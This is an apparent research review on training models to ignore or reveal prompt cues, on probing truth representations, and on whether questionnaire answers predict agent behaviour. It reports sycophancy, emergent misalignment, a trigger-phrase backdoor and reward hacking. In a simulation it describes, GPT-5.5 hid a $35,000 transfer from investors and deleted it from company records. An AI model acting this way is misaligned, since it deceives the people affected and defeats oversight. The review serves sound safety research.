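Developers sometimes want a model to ignore part of a prompt. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist users who suggest an answer. They recorded the model's reply to a multiple-choice question, added a sentence to the prompt in which the user favoured one of the options, and fine-tuned the model to give the recorded reply to the new prompt. This method, *consistency training*, needs no answer key because the training targets are the model's own replies.

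To measure sycophancy, the researchers suggested a wrong option and subtracted how often the model chose that option anyway:

bias = share choosing the wrong option when the user suggests it − share choosing it with no suggestion

On question sets kept out of training, the bias fell from 23 percentage points to 3. In a control model trained on its own replies to plain questions, it fell only to 16. The training also helped with a form of pressure it hadn't included. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original model abandoned 50% of its correct answers and the trained one 17%.

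In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to five Google models. Gemma 3 27B resisted wrong suggestions on exam questions 67.8% of the time before training and 79.5% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion rose by about one point for Gemma and fell by about one point for Gemini.

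A model trained to resist wrong suggestions could learn to avoid whatever the user proposes rather than to ignore it. Chua and colleagues guarded against this by suggesting options at random in training, so that the user was sometimes right. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer. Both groups tested only wrong suggestions, so a model that distrusts every suggestion would score very well on their tests.

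A model may still process a sentence even when it behaves as if the sentence weren't there. Irpan and colleagues compared the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B on prompts with and without the user's opinion. As training made the replies to the two kinds of prompt more alike, the activations moved further apart. Training the activations to match instead reduced sycophancy about equally well. So there seem to be at least two ways for a network to stop acting on a cue.

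### Whether the habit spreads to conditions that matter

In consistency training, the added words never change the correct answer, as in the third example about Peru. A model might therefore learn to disregard only the user's opinion, or it might learn to disregard anything added to the direct question, which would make it worse at hypotheticals.

The training seems to reduce bias from some misleading influences it did not include. Chua and colleagues tested eight of these, including irrelevant facts and examples with wrong labels. The average bias fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. But the model had not learned to disregard everything except the core of the question. Its bias hardly changed when the prompt contained a worked argument for a wrong answer, and its answers did not become more consistent when a question was reworded.

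The researchers also tested whether they had taught the model to ignore instructions. Its score on a general test of instruction-following went from 8.35 before training to 8.41 after. Half of the training data was ordinary instructions, which require a model to read the whole prompt. When the training data left these out, the score was 8.25. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes. The user's words should determine the output in those tasks, so this is the closest evidence so far that consistency training can make a model ignore too much.

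Repeating a mistake isn't the same as reasoning from a supposition, though, and a model may simply have become more likely to correct errors. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might generalise wrongly by "ignoring too much information" and that their checks were not exhaustive. Neither group tested hypothetical premises, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. Researchers could easily run one by measuring the collapse rate on questions like the one about Paris and Italy before and after the training.

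Consistency training can increase sycophancy if the model's own behaviour is a poor training target. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the methods it tested reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but made models more sycophantic. The paper's explanation is that agreeing with the user is a consistent policy, so training for consistency reinforces it. Chua and colleagues avoided this problem because their target replies came from prompts that contained no opinion to agree with.

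### Frames that change what a model learns

Wording can have a large effect in training even when it appears in every example, unlike in the cases above, where some examples needed the frame and others didn't. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AIs should enslave humans.

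In a control experiment, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the users asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not develop the broad misbehaviour. Since the replies were the same in both datasets, the difference must have come from the requests. If the model had ignored the teaching purpose, it should have learned the same thing from both.

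Every example in the second dataset called for flawed code, so nothing in it specifically rewarded attention to that purpose. The model seems to have understood the purpose already, before fine-tuning. Giving a teacher the flawed code she asked for is helpful, so the model could produce the target replies without much change to its general conduct. But slipping flaws into an unsuspecting user's code is malicious, and a model can make such replies more probable by becoming more malicious overall.

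In 2025, two groups turned this idea into a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Daniel Tan and colleagues added an instruction to show an unwanted trait to the training prompts, then left it out when they used the model. In a simple demonstration, all the training replies were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the added instruction was that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The technique also reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on flawed code.

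Nevan Wichers and colleagues used a similar method on training data that contained bad solutions, such as programs that pass the given tests but fail on other inputs. Asking for such programs during training made models less likely to write them later without being asked. An instruction worked better if it strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training.

That last finding supports the explanation based on how much the model has to change. Suppose a model gives a flawed reply a probability of 0.01 without an instruction and 0.6 with one. By the formula above, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.5, which leaves much less for training to correct. Tan and colleagues propose the same mechanism and also use it to explain the result with the teaching purpose.

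These experiments don't show what the model learned about the frame. It might have learned to write flawed code only when someone asks for it, or very little, because it would already have written such code when asked. The difference matters for safety because a conditional habit could return when a later prompt resembles the training prompts. Betley and colleagues showed that such habits are possible. They trained a model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its broad misbehaviour appeared only with the phrase. The right output in that dataset depended on the phrase, so the model had to use it.

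The frames were also requests and stated purposes rather than suppositions. If the training prompts had said "suppose you were an assistant that hid security flaws", the model might have shown the behaviour only under that supposition, or it might have carried it over into ordinary conversation. The results with requests make the first outcome plausible, but they don't establish it.

### Training on edits that may change the answer

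Another approach is to train models on examples of conditions that sometimes change their behaviour and sometimes don't. *Would this change your answer?* describes an automated way to produce these examples. A model answers a large number of prompts, many from real conversations, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour in its replies. The second model then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

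In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program could produce, making this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This case becomes a training question about whether renaming the variables would change the description, and the correct answer is "yes". The answer to such a question is "yes" if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15.

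The training sets contained about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Half the answers were "yes" and half were "no". The same conversation could appear with one edit that made the answer "yes" and another that made it "no", so a model that ignored the edit could not tell the two questions apart.

Both models improved substantially on investigations they hadn't been trained on, including some based on conversations from a different source. They predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations. The training also carried over to a new task, in which the models gave a verdict on a personal dispute after the user had stated an opinion, and then had to say whether the verdict would change without that opinion.

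Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion would change the verdict and in 9% of those where it wouldn't. Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no" before training, and training raised its rate of correct "yes" answers only to 11%. It did better on exam questions with a planted hint, where the rate rose from 19% to 45% with almost no incorrect "yes" answers.

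These gains show that models can learn to take a stated change into account, but they aren't evidence of privileged access, because neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues found this advantage in the same two models, on a narrower task with planted hints. The newer paper suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that models need more training before it appears on more varied questions.

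Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar did, can change that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* tries to avoid this by training one version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour in ordinary conversation. The penalty kept the behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve the predictions.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Their explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

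### Training a model to reveal the effect of a cue

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would let someone else answer the hypothetical question. They gave a model a question with a planted cue, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the same question without the cue. A second model read the reasoning written with the cue and predicted the answer to the question without it. Training reinforced reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the reasoning was misleading, the first model rewrote it to be more explicit about the cue, and the researchers trained on the rewritten version if it also led to a correct prediction.

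Consistency training uses much the same pair of prompts but is meant to remove the cue's influence, whereas Hase and Potts let the model keep following the cue as long as its reasoning makes this clear. In one of their examples, a trained model argued that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, noted that the user disagreed, and wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

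The researchers scored the second model's ability to detect a cue's influence with

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A model that reported following every cue would score zero, because its false-alarm rate would be 100%. On a dataset of logic problems, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the score rose by 31 to 48 points. Most of the gain came from the reasoning, since a second model that saw only the answers improved very little.

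The results were much weaker when the cue did not favour an answer. With cues against an option, such as marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for cues in favour. Hase and Potts point out that the negative cues rely on negation, which language models have often handled badly.

They also trained models on more varied changes to questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". On the logic problems, this improved the second model's predictions by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved because the models' answers became more predictable, not because their reasoning became more informative. Training on planted cues did not help with these rewritten questions, or vice versa, so a model had to learn to reveal the effect of each kind of change separately.

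## What changes inside the model when it plays along

If a model answers "France" to the Paris question, we can't tell from the answer whether it skipped the premise or failed to use it. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its activations to investigate whether it distinguishes "true in this pretence" from "true".

### Directions and probes

The activations at each layer form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept has a *linear representation* if one direction in that space corresponds to more of that concept. If factuality has a linear representation, the activations for true statements lie further along some direction than those for false ones.

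A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers give a model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations *a*, and choose weights *w* so that a weighted sum comes out high for the true ones and low for the false ones:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + constant

Researchers then use the probe to score statements it wasn't trained on. This often works well. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), such a probe was over 95% accurate in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B.

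But a probe finds whatever separates its training examples. True answers are usually also the answers an assistant ought to give, so a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect whether an answer is appropriate.

### Conversations that invert the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) paired yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with both possible answers. They trained a probe to tell the true answers from the false ones using Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. On new questions, the probe now scored the false answers higher than the true ones.

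Opposite day changes which answer is appropriate, and the model mostly followed it. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it still answered about 12% of the questions as direct ones (the collapse rate). The first probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate.

The researchers therefore trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, still labelled by what is really true. They summarised its results with

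margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

They then inserted two ready-made conversations into Gemma's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a role play about chakras (the energy centres of some spiritual traditions), the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly stable in both, but the margin for questions tied to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative.

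The paper shows the margins only as graphs, but the model's answers changed in a similar way. The table gives their accuracy.

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

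The scoring for consciousness assumes that a language model has no experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to this objection, and the reversal on them was complete.

The probe also inverted when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a role rather than changing its beliefs, and the speed of the swings supports that interpretation. The 12B version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker inversion, and the 4B version showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but its initial answers to the consciousness questions were too poor for the longer test.

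### When the text is openly fiction

Lampinen and colleagues also tested two conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. The probe's scores barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious, but still much less than after the other conversations.

This is the study's best evidence that the model registers an explicit frame. However, the questions that followed the story were about the real world. The story was a neutral frame because it didn't change the right answer to a question like "Does anyone live inside the sun?" The stable scores show that the fiction didn't carry over to questions about reality, but not how the probe would score "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?"

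*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They scored false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Given a prompt describing the character, the model answered every identity question in character. The prompt shifted the scores slightly in favour of the character's beliefs over the other false statements, but those beliefs still scored outside the range of true statements.

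Fine-tuning on a character's answers had a similarly small effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned models defended 14.2% of these claims, often retracting the rest while still in character. By contrast, training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

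Prompting a model to play Darwin barely changed the probe's output, while a conversation about chakras inverted it. This may be because the pretence was explicit only in the Darwin prompt; in the chakras conversation, the model spoke as itself. But the studies also used different models, probes and questions. A cleaner test would replay the chakras conversation with one added line saying that it is a scene from a play.

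### What a shifted probe can mean

A probe's score for a statement can change even when the text added before it is irrelevant. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how premises placed before statements affected several probes. A premise that children are playing in water raised the score of "The children are wet", as it should. But for probes trained without premises, an unrelated or garbled premise often moved the score about as much as the relevant one. Training with premises reduced the problem without removing it. In Llama 2 7B, the irrelevant text still had roughly 40% to 80% of the relevant premise's effect.

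A model's answers can be just as easy to disturb. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements about invented things before a factual question. The 21 models they tested often stopped agreeing with more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from familiar fiction generally caused fewer of these reversals.

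This fault can't fully explain Lampinen and colleagues' results. Extra text alone should also have disturbed the margin for general facts, but that margin held after the same conversations. The direction may still have changed its meaning for the topic under discussion, though. In a separate test, the researchers pushed Gemma's activations in a direction that normally makes it say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras.

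Playing a role could cause such a change. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, which can make probes less reliable. The role can also be measured. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a direction, present in all three models tested, that runs from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as ghost and hermit. Tracking that direction alongside factuality would show whether the two change together.

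A high probe score also doesn't necessarily mean that a statement is true in reality. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred between most of the kinds of truth it tested, including truth in fiction, but not to sycophantic lying. If one direction covers both ordinary and fictional truth, something else in the activations must indicate which one applies.

### Telling the impossible from the improbable

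A model can more easily treat a premise as pretence if it detects that the premise departs from reality. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with "yesterday").

Researchers took pairs of sentences from two categories, subtracted the activations at one full stop from those at the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction, such as from probable to impossible. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. They derived the directions from one dataset and tested them on three others. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did as well as or better than the usual method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences. During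 training, nonsense was the first category to become distinguishable, and the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged last.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions in Gemma 2 9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible. In the table, 1 means everyone.

| Someone is about to… | People's answers | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
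|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

So the model has information about what is possible that mostly doesn't show up in its word probabilities. Adding the directions to a model's activations also changed what it wrote. Gemma 2 2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon", but shifting its activations towards the impossible made it write "new song" and "video game" instead.

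None of these sentences contained a frame. The study shows that a model can recognise a strange event, and it could do so equally well whether it read "suppose someone cleaned a cloud" or "someone cleaned a cloud". Models can also detect the wording of a hypothetical. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an internal feature that responds to phrases such as "would have". Strengthening it filled the output with hypothetical statements, even when the prompt was about photosynthesis. Neither ability guarantees that the model will apply a premise.

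### Two colours for one cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that models keep a pretence separate from reality. They gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts that described a cup as blue in reality but green in a painting, then mentioned the cup again. Probes on the model's activations at that last mention recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes could also recover both colours when the second came from a belief, a dream or a hypothetical ("If things were different, the cup would be green").

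Because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also changed the model's activations directly. In one example from their companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. The researchers then run the model on a matching text about a red cup and copy a small part of those activations into the first run. The answer changes to "red", so that part must affect the answer.

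The aim of the painting experiment was to find the part of the model that selects which context the answer comes from. Swapping one learned direction made Qwen give the painted colour in 88% of cases, and swapping four made it do so every time. Swapping a random direction had the same effect in 58% of cases, so only the excess over 58% counts as evidence. Directions learned on one kind of context also worked on others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models. These models therefore seem to use much the same internal tag for hypotheticals, beliefs, paintings and the past.

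The word "might" was an exception. When a text stated both what someone believed and what they might believe, and models were asked about the possible belief, they put between 40% and 96% of the probability on the actual belief, which looks like collapse.

The model may not reason from a value even when it is tagged correctly. Steele and colleagues added a rule that blue and green cups go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. One swap always changed the colour Qwen reported but never the person it chose. A different swap always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the first swap also changed the person 49% of the time. The researchers forced these mismatches, so the result doesn't show how often they arise naturally. Still, it means that finding "green" in the activations doesn't establish that the model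 will reason from "green".

### An internal test of collapse

A test of collapse would compare a model's activations on the direct question with those on the same question under a frame. Archimedes proposed a comparison of this kind for self-prediction. For false premises, it needs at least three prompts:

- In which country does the Eiffel Tower stand?
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?
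- If New York were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?

The third is a neutral frame, and it has to mention Italy. Otherwise the word alone could explain why the activations moved towards "Italy".

Suppose a probe that distinguishes "Italy" from "France" as the coming answer gives a score of 0.1 with neither premise, 0.9 with the premise about Paris, and 0.4 with the premise about New York, which has no bearing on the tower. The Paris premise raises the score by 0.8 and the New York premise raises it by 0.3, so only the remaining 0.5 is evidence that the model inferred what the Paris premise implies. If both premises raised the score equally, the model might only be responding to the word "Italy".

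Combined with the model's actual reply to the question about Paris, the activations could separate cases that look identical from outside:

| What the activations contain | Reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No trace that Paris is in Italy | France | The model skipped the premise |
| The premise, but not "Italy" as the tower's country | France | It registered the premise but didn't combine it with the tower's location |
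| "Italy" as the tower's country | France | It worked out the framed answer, but something else decided the reply |
| "Italy" as the tower's country | Italy | It followed the frame |

The first row is the hardest to establish, because a probe that finds no trace may be a poor probe. To get stronger evidence for the other rows, researchers could copy the activations that seem to carry the framed answer into a run on the direct question and check whether the reply changes from "France" to "Italy". They would repeat this with activations from the New York prompt, which should not change the reply.

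Steele and colleagues' experiments come closest to this test, but their texts state the colours or give clues to them. The model learned a great deal in training that places the Eiffel Tower in France, but nothing to suggest that the cup is blue.

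## Evaluations that describe a situation instead of staging it

To find out how an AI agent behaves when it comes across fraud, testers can build a mock company with mailboxes and files, let the agent work there, and read everything it did. They can also describe the company in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. Describing the company takes much less effort, so many tests of models' values and safety use this method. These tests produce answers to hypothetical questions, which developers may then treat as predictions of how the model will behave.

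Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Edward James Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's questionnaire answers reveal little about agents built on that model. In one item from the tests they criticise, the model is asked to imagine it is babysitting and to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. A model could easily choose the safe option without having good values.

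An agent is a language model inside a *scaffold*, software that feeds it information, carries out the actions it requests and stores notes between steps. Anyone who infers an agent's safety from a questionnaire has to assume that the model's answers without a scaffold match what it does inside one, and that its behaviour in the situations described carries over to the many others in which people will use the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they think testers have neglected.

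### Four differences between a model and an agent

A model that reads a description of a situation gets different inputs from an agent in that situation. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, the model reads in a questionnaire that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent in that position would receive a cheerful email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that the upgrade means its own replacement, and it might never think of copying itself, because nobody has suggested it.

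An agent's possible actions are also different, since it can combine many small steps instead of choosing from a short list. It gets feedback from its surroundings after each step and adjusts. The scaffold gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which changes the model's internal processing.

A simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), shows how much a short description can leave out. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and asked it to tell investors that $180,000 was left to distribute. The files listed a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and a lawyer's note told him not to send any figure before she had approved it. GPT-5.5 sent the notices, drafted a friendly reply to an investor that left out the transfer, and removed the transfer from the company's records when the founder called it outdated.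 It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes. A questionnaire might reduce this to "Would you help a founder hide a payment from investors?", which states outright what GPT-5.5 had to infer.

### How much the differences matter

The answers may still be informative despite these differences. Filling in a personality questionnaire is very different from going to a party, but psychologists can use one to measure extraversion if people's scores correlate with how outgoing they are in daily life. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves use this example to explain *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Each of the four differences is a problem only if it stops the answers from predicting conduct, and the evidence for that is uneven.

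Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that small changes in the wording of an input often change a model's answer. If a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer wrongly predicts what the model would do. But an agent's behavior also varies with wording, so the forecast should be of how often it acts a certain way, which testers could estimate by averaging answers over many wordings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that averages help much, because actions often differ in kind rather than degree.

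Some of their evidence on actions and internal processing shows that agents can do more with tools or scaffolds, not that they are inclined to act differently. One model with tools answered 27.3% of questions about time correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. A simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Greater ability still matters because it makes a wrong forecast more harmful. Testers can also fix part of the problem by removing the answer options and letting the model reason before it replies.

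Interaction is harder to capture in a description. GPT-5.5 received a series of requests rather than a single question about fraud. Most of them looked like ordinary office work, and it had helped with several before it refused.

The most relevant evidence comes from comparing the same models in chat and as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. None of the models were asked to predict their own behaviour, but the studies show that a scaffold can change what a model will do.

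Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also question why the answers would be informative, and consider two possible reasons. The first is that the model might react to a description just as it would to the real situation, but this becomes less likely as models get better at telling the two apart. The second is that the model might predict its own behaviour. To do so, it would have to know how it behaves and report this honestly, and *Strangers to Themselves* gives little reason to think that current models have this knowledge. Brief descriptions make the prediction harder because two lines of text fit thousands of situations, and a good forecast would have to cover all of them, including the rare ones in which the model does something catastrophic.

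People's answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from how they behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which answers to hypothetical moral problems diverged further from real behaviour when the problems gave less context, and another in which answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict what people did in a real one. The first study suggests that fuller descriptions could reduce the gap.

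They call their case preliminary and accept that it is an open empirical question whether answers generalise to agents. Since January 2026, several groups have compared models' answers with their behaviour, though not all used agents.

### Preferences, advice and effort

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models act on preferences they have stated in other conversations. They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between two possible donation recipients at a time, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients, and turned each model's choices into a ranking. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single reply, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

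They then looked for effects of these preferences in new conversations.

| What the models did | Link with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advised a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused to give donation advice | More often for less-preferred recipients, in all five models |
| Answered reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear link in two |
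| Completed tasks with tools to win money for a recipient | No significant link in any model |

The stated preferences predicted advice almost perfectly, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" require the same comparison. The prompt for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have led models to use their own preferences. The result is still useful to anyone who runs a chatbot, because chatbots give advice.

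The effects on reading questions were tiny. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The tests with tools could not have detected an effect that small, because they used only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients, which gave 1,325 attempts per group on the easier set of tasks. Slama and colleagues warn that the null result should be treated with caution.

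*Value Leakage* (2026) found that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Models' preferences may therefore affect their effort in some tasks with tools but not in others.

A model's stated preference can also be true even if it doesn't affect the model's effort. An assistant that prefers one charity but reads just as carefully for another is doing its job. The result shows that a preference is a poor basis for predicting effort. It doesn't show that the models wrongly predict their own conduct, because nobody asked them whether they would work harder for a favourite charity.

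Two other papers report similar gaps. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven models' choices between outcomes fitted a single ranking, which correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the calculation, but that these preferences failed to motivate the models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict what they would do in the last round of economic games, when no later moves could complicate the decision. The most consistent errors were about how much money the model would win for itself.

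### Intentions in the same conversation and in a new one

Personality questions predict behaviour poorly even in people, so when they fail to predict a model's behaviour, the problem may be the questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. The Big Five inventory covers broad traits, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other questionnaire uses statements about a particular act, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a gambling game. It is based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intention to do something is the best predictor of whether they will do it.

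The models then played the card game, answered questions under pressure to agree with a group, stated and revised their confidence in answers, and took a test of implicit bias. The researchers repeated each combination under 54 settings, varying the system prompt, the randomness of the output and the policy that the questionnaire asked about. The correlations show whether a model behaved more in line with a policy in the settings where it endorsed that policy more strongly.

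| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Giving in to the group | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

(The honesty figures use the model's stated attitude and the others its stated intention.)

When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the correlation between them averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, which is within the range found in people. On the same tasks, the best correlations for the Big Five were between 0.06 and 0.07, and none differed reliably from zero. A model's answers about whether it is generally agreeable are therefore almost no help in predicting whether it gives in to a group.

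The result for group pressure shows why testers should use separate conversations. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions seemed to predict their behaviour fairly well, but in separate conversations the link disappeared. The models' answers stayed fairly similar, while their behaviour changed depending on whether the questionnaire came before the task. Reading about a policy in the questionnaire seems to have made the models adopt it.

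The link between what models said and what they did was much more stable for honesty, perhaps because training shapes both how a model describes its confidence and how it expresses it. The link was even more stable for implicit bias, but it was reversed, with models giving more stereotyped responses in the settings where they declared a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this from similar findings in people and counted it as agreement with the theory. In a safety test, a reassuring answer can therefore be a sign of worse behavior.

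The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Across the four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive link between self-descriptions and behaviour in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more stable but didn't bring any other model's behaviour into line with them.

### What counts as an answer

The answer options can change the result as much as the questions do. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between two values at a time from a set of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. It ranked the values once from each set of choices and compared the two rankings.

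When models had to choose one side every time, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 after the researchers let models reply "equal" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those replies out of the ranking. A forced choice makes a model pick a side even when it has hardly any preference, and these near-random choices had obscured the stronger preferences.

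But when models could also reply "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many gave these replies so often that too few decisions remained for a meaningful ranking, so the drop doesn't show that they acted against their values. A published figure for the gap between a model's statements and its choices therefore means little unless the reader knows which answers the model could give.

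Mahajan and colleagues also only described the dilemmas, so they didn't observe how models act in them. Their comparison shows how well general statements predict answers to detailed hypotheticals, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by having models give advice in their own words. The team, most of whom work at Google, rewrote statements from psychological questionnaires as claims about advice, such as recommending that people think before acting. From these they produced 2,357 everyday scenarios, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged each scenario. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.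 All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking.

The researchers asked 25 models how much they agreed with the statements and compared their answers with the advice they gave. For this comparison they used only scenarios that people disagreed about, because a model may have learned the accepted answer to the clear ones. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

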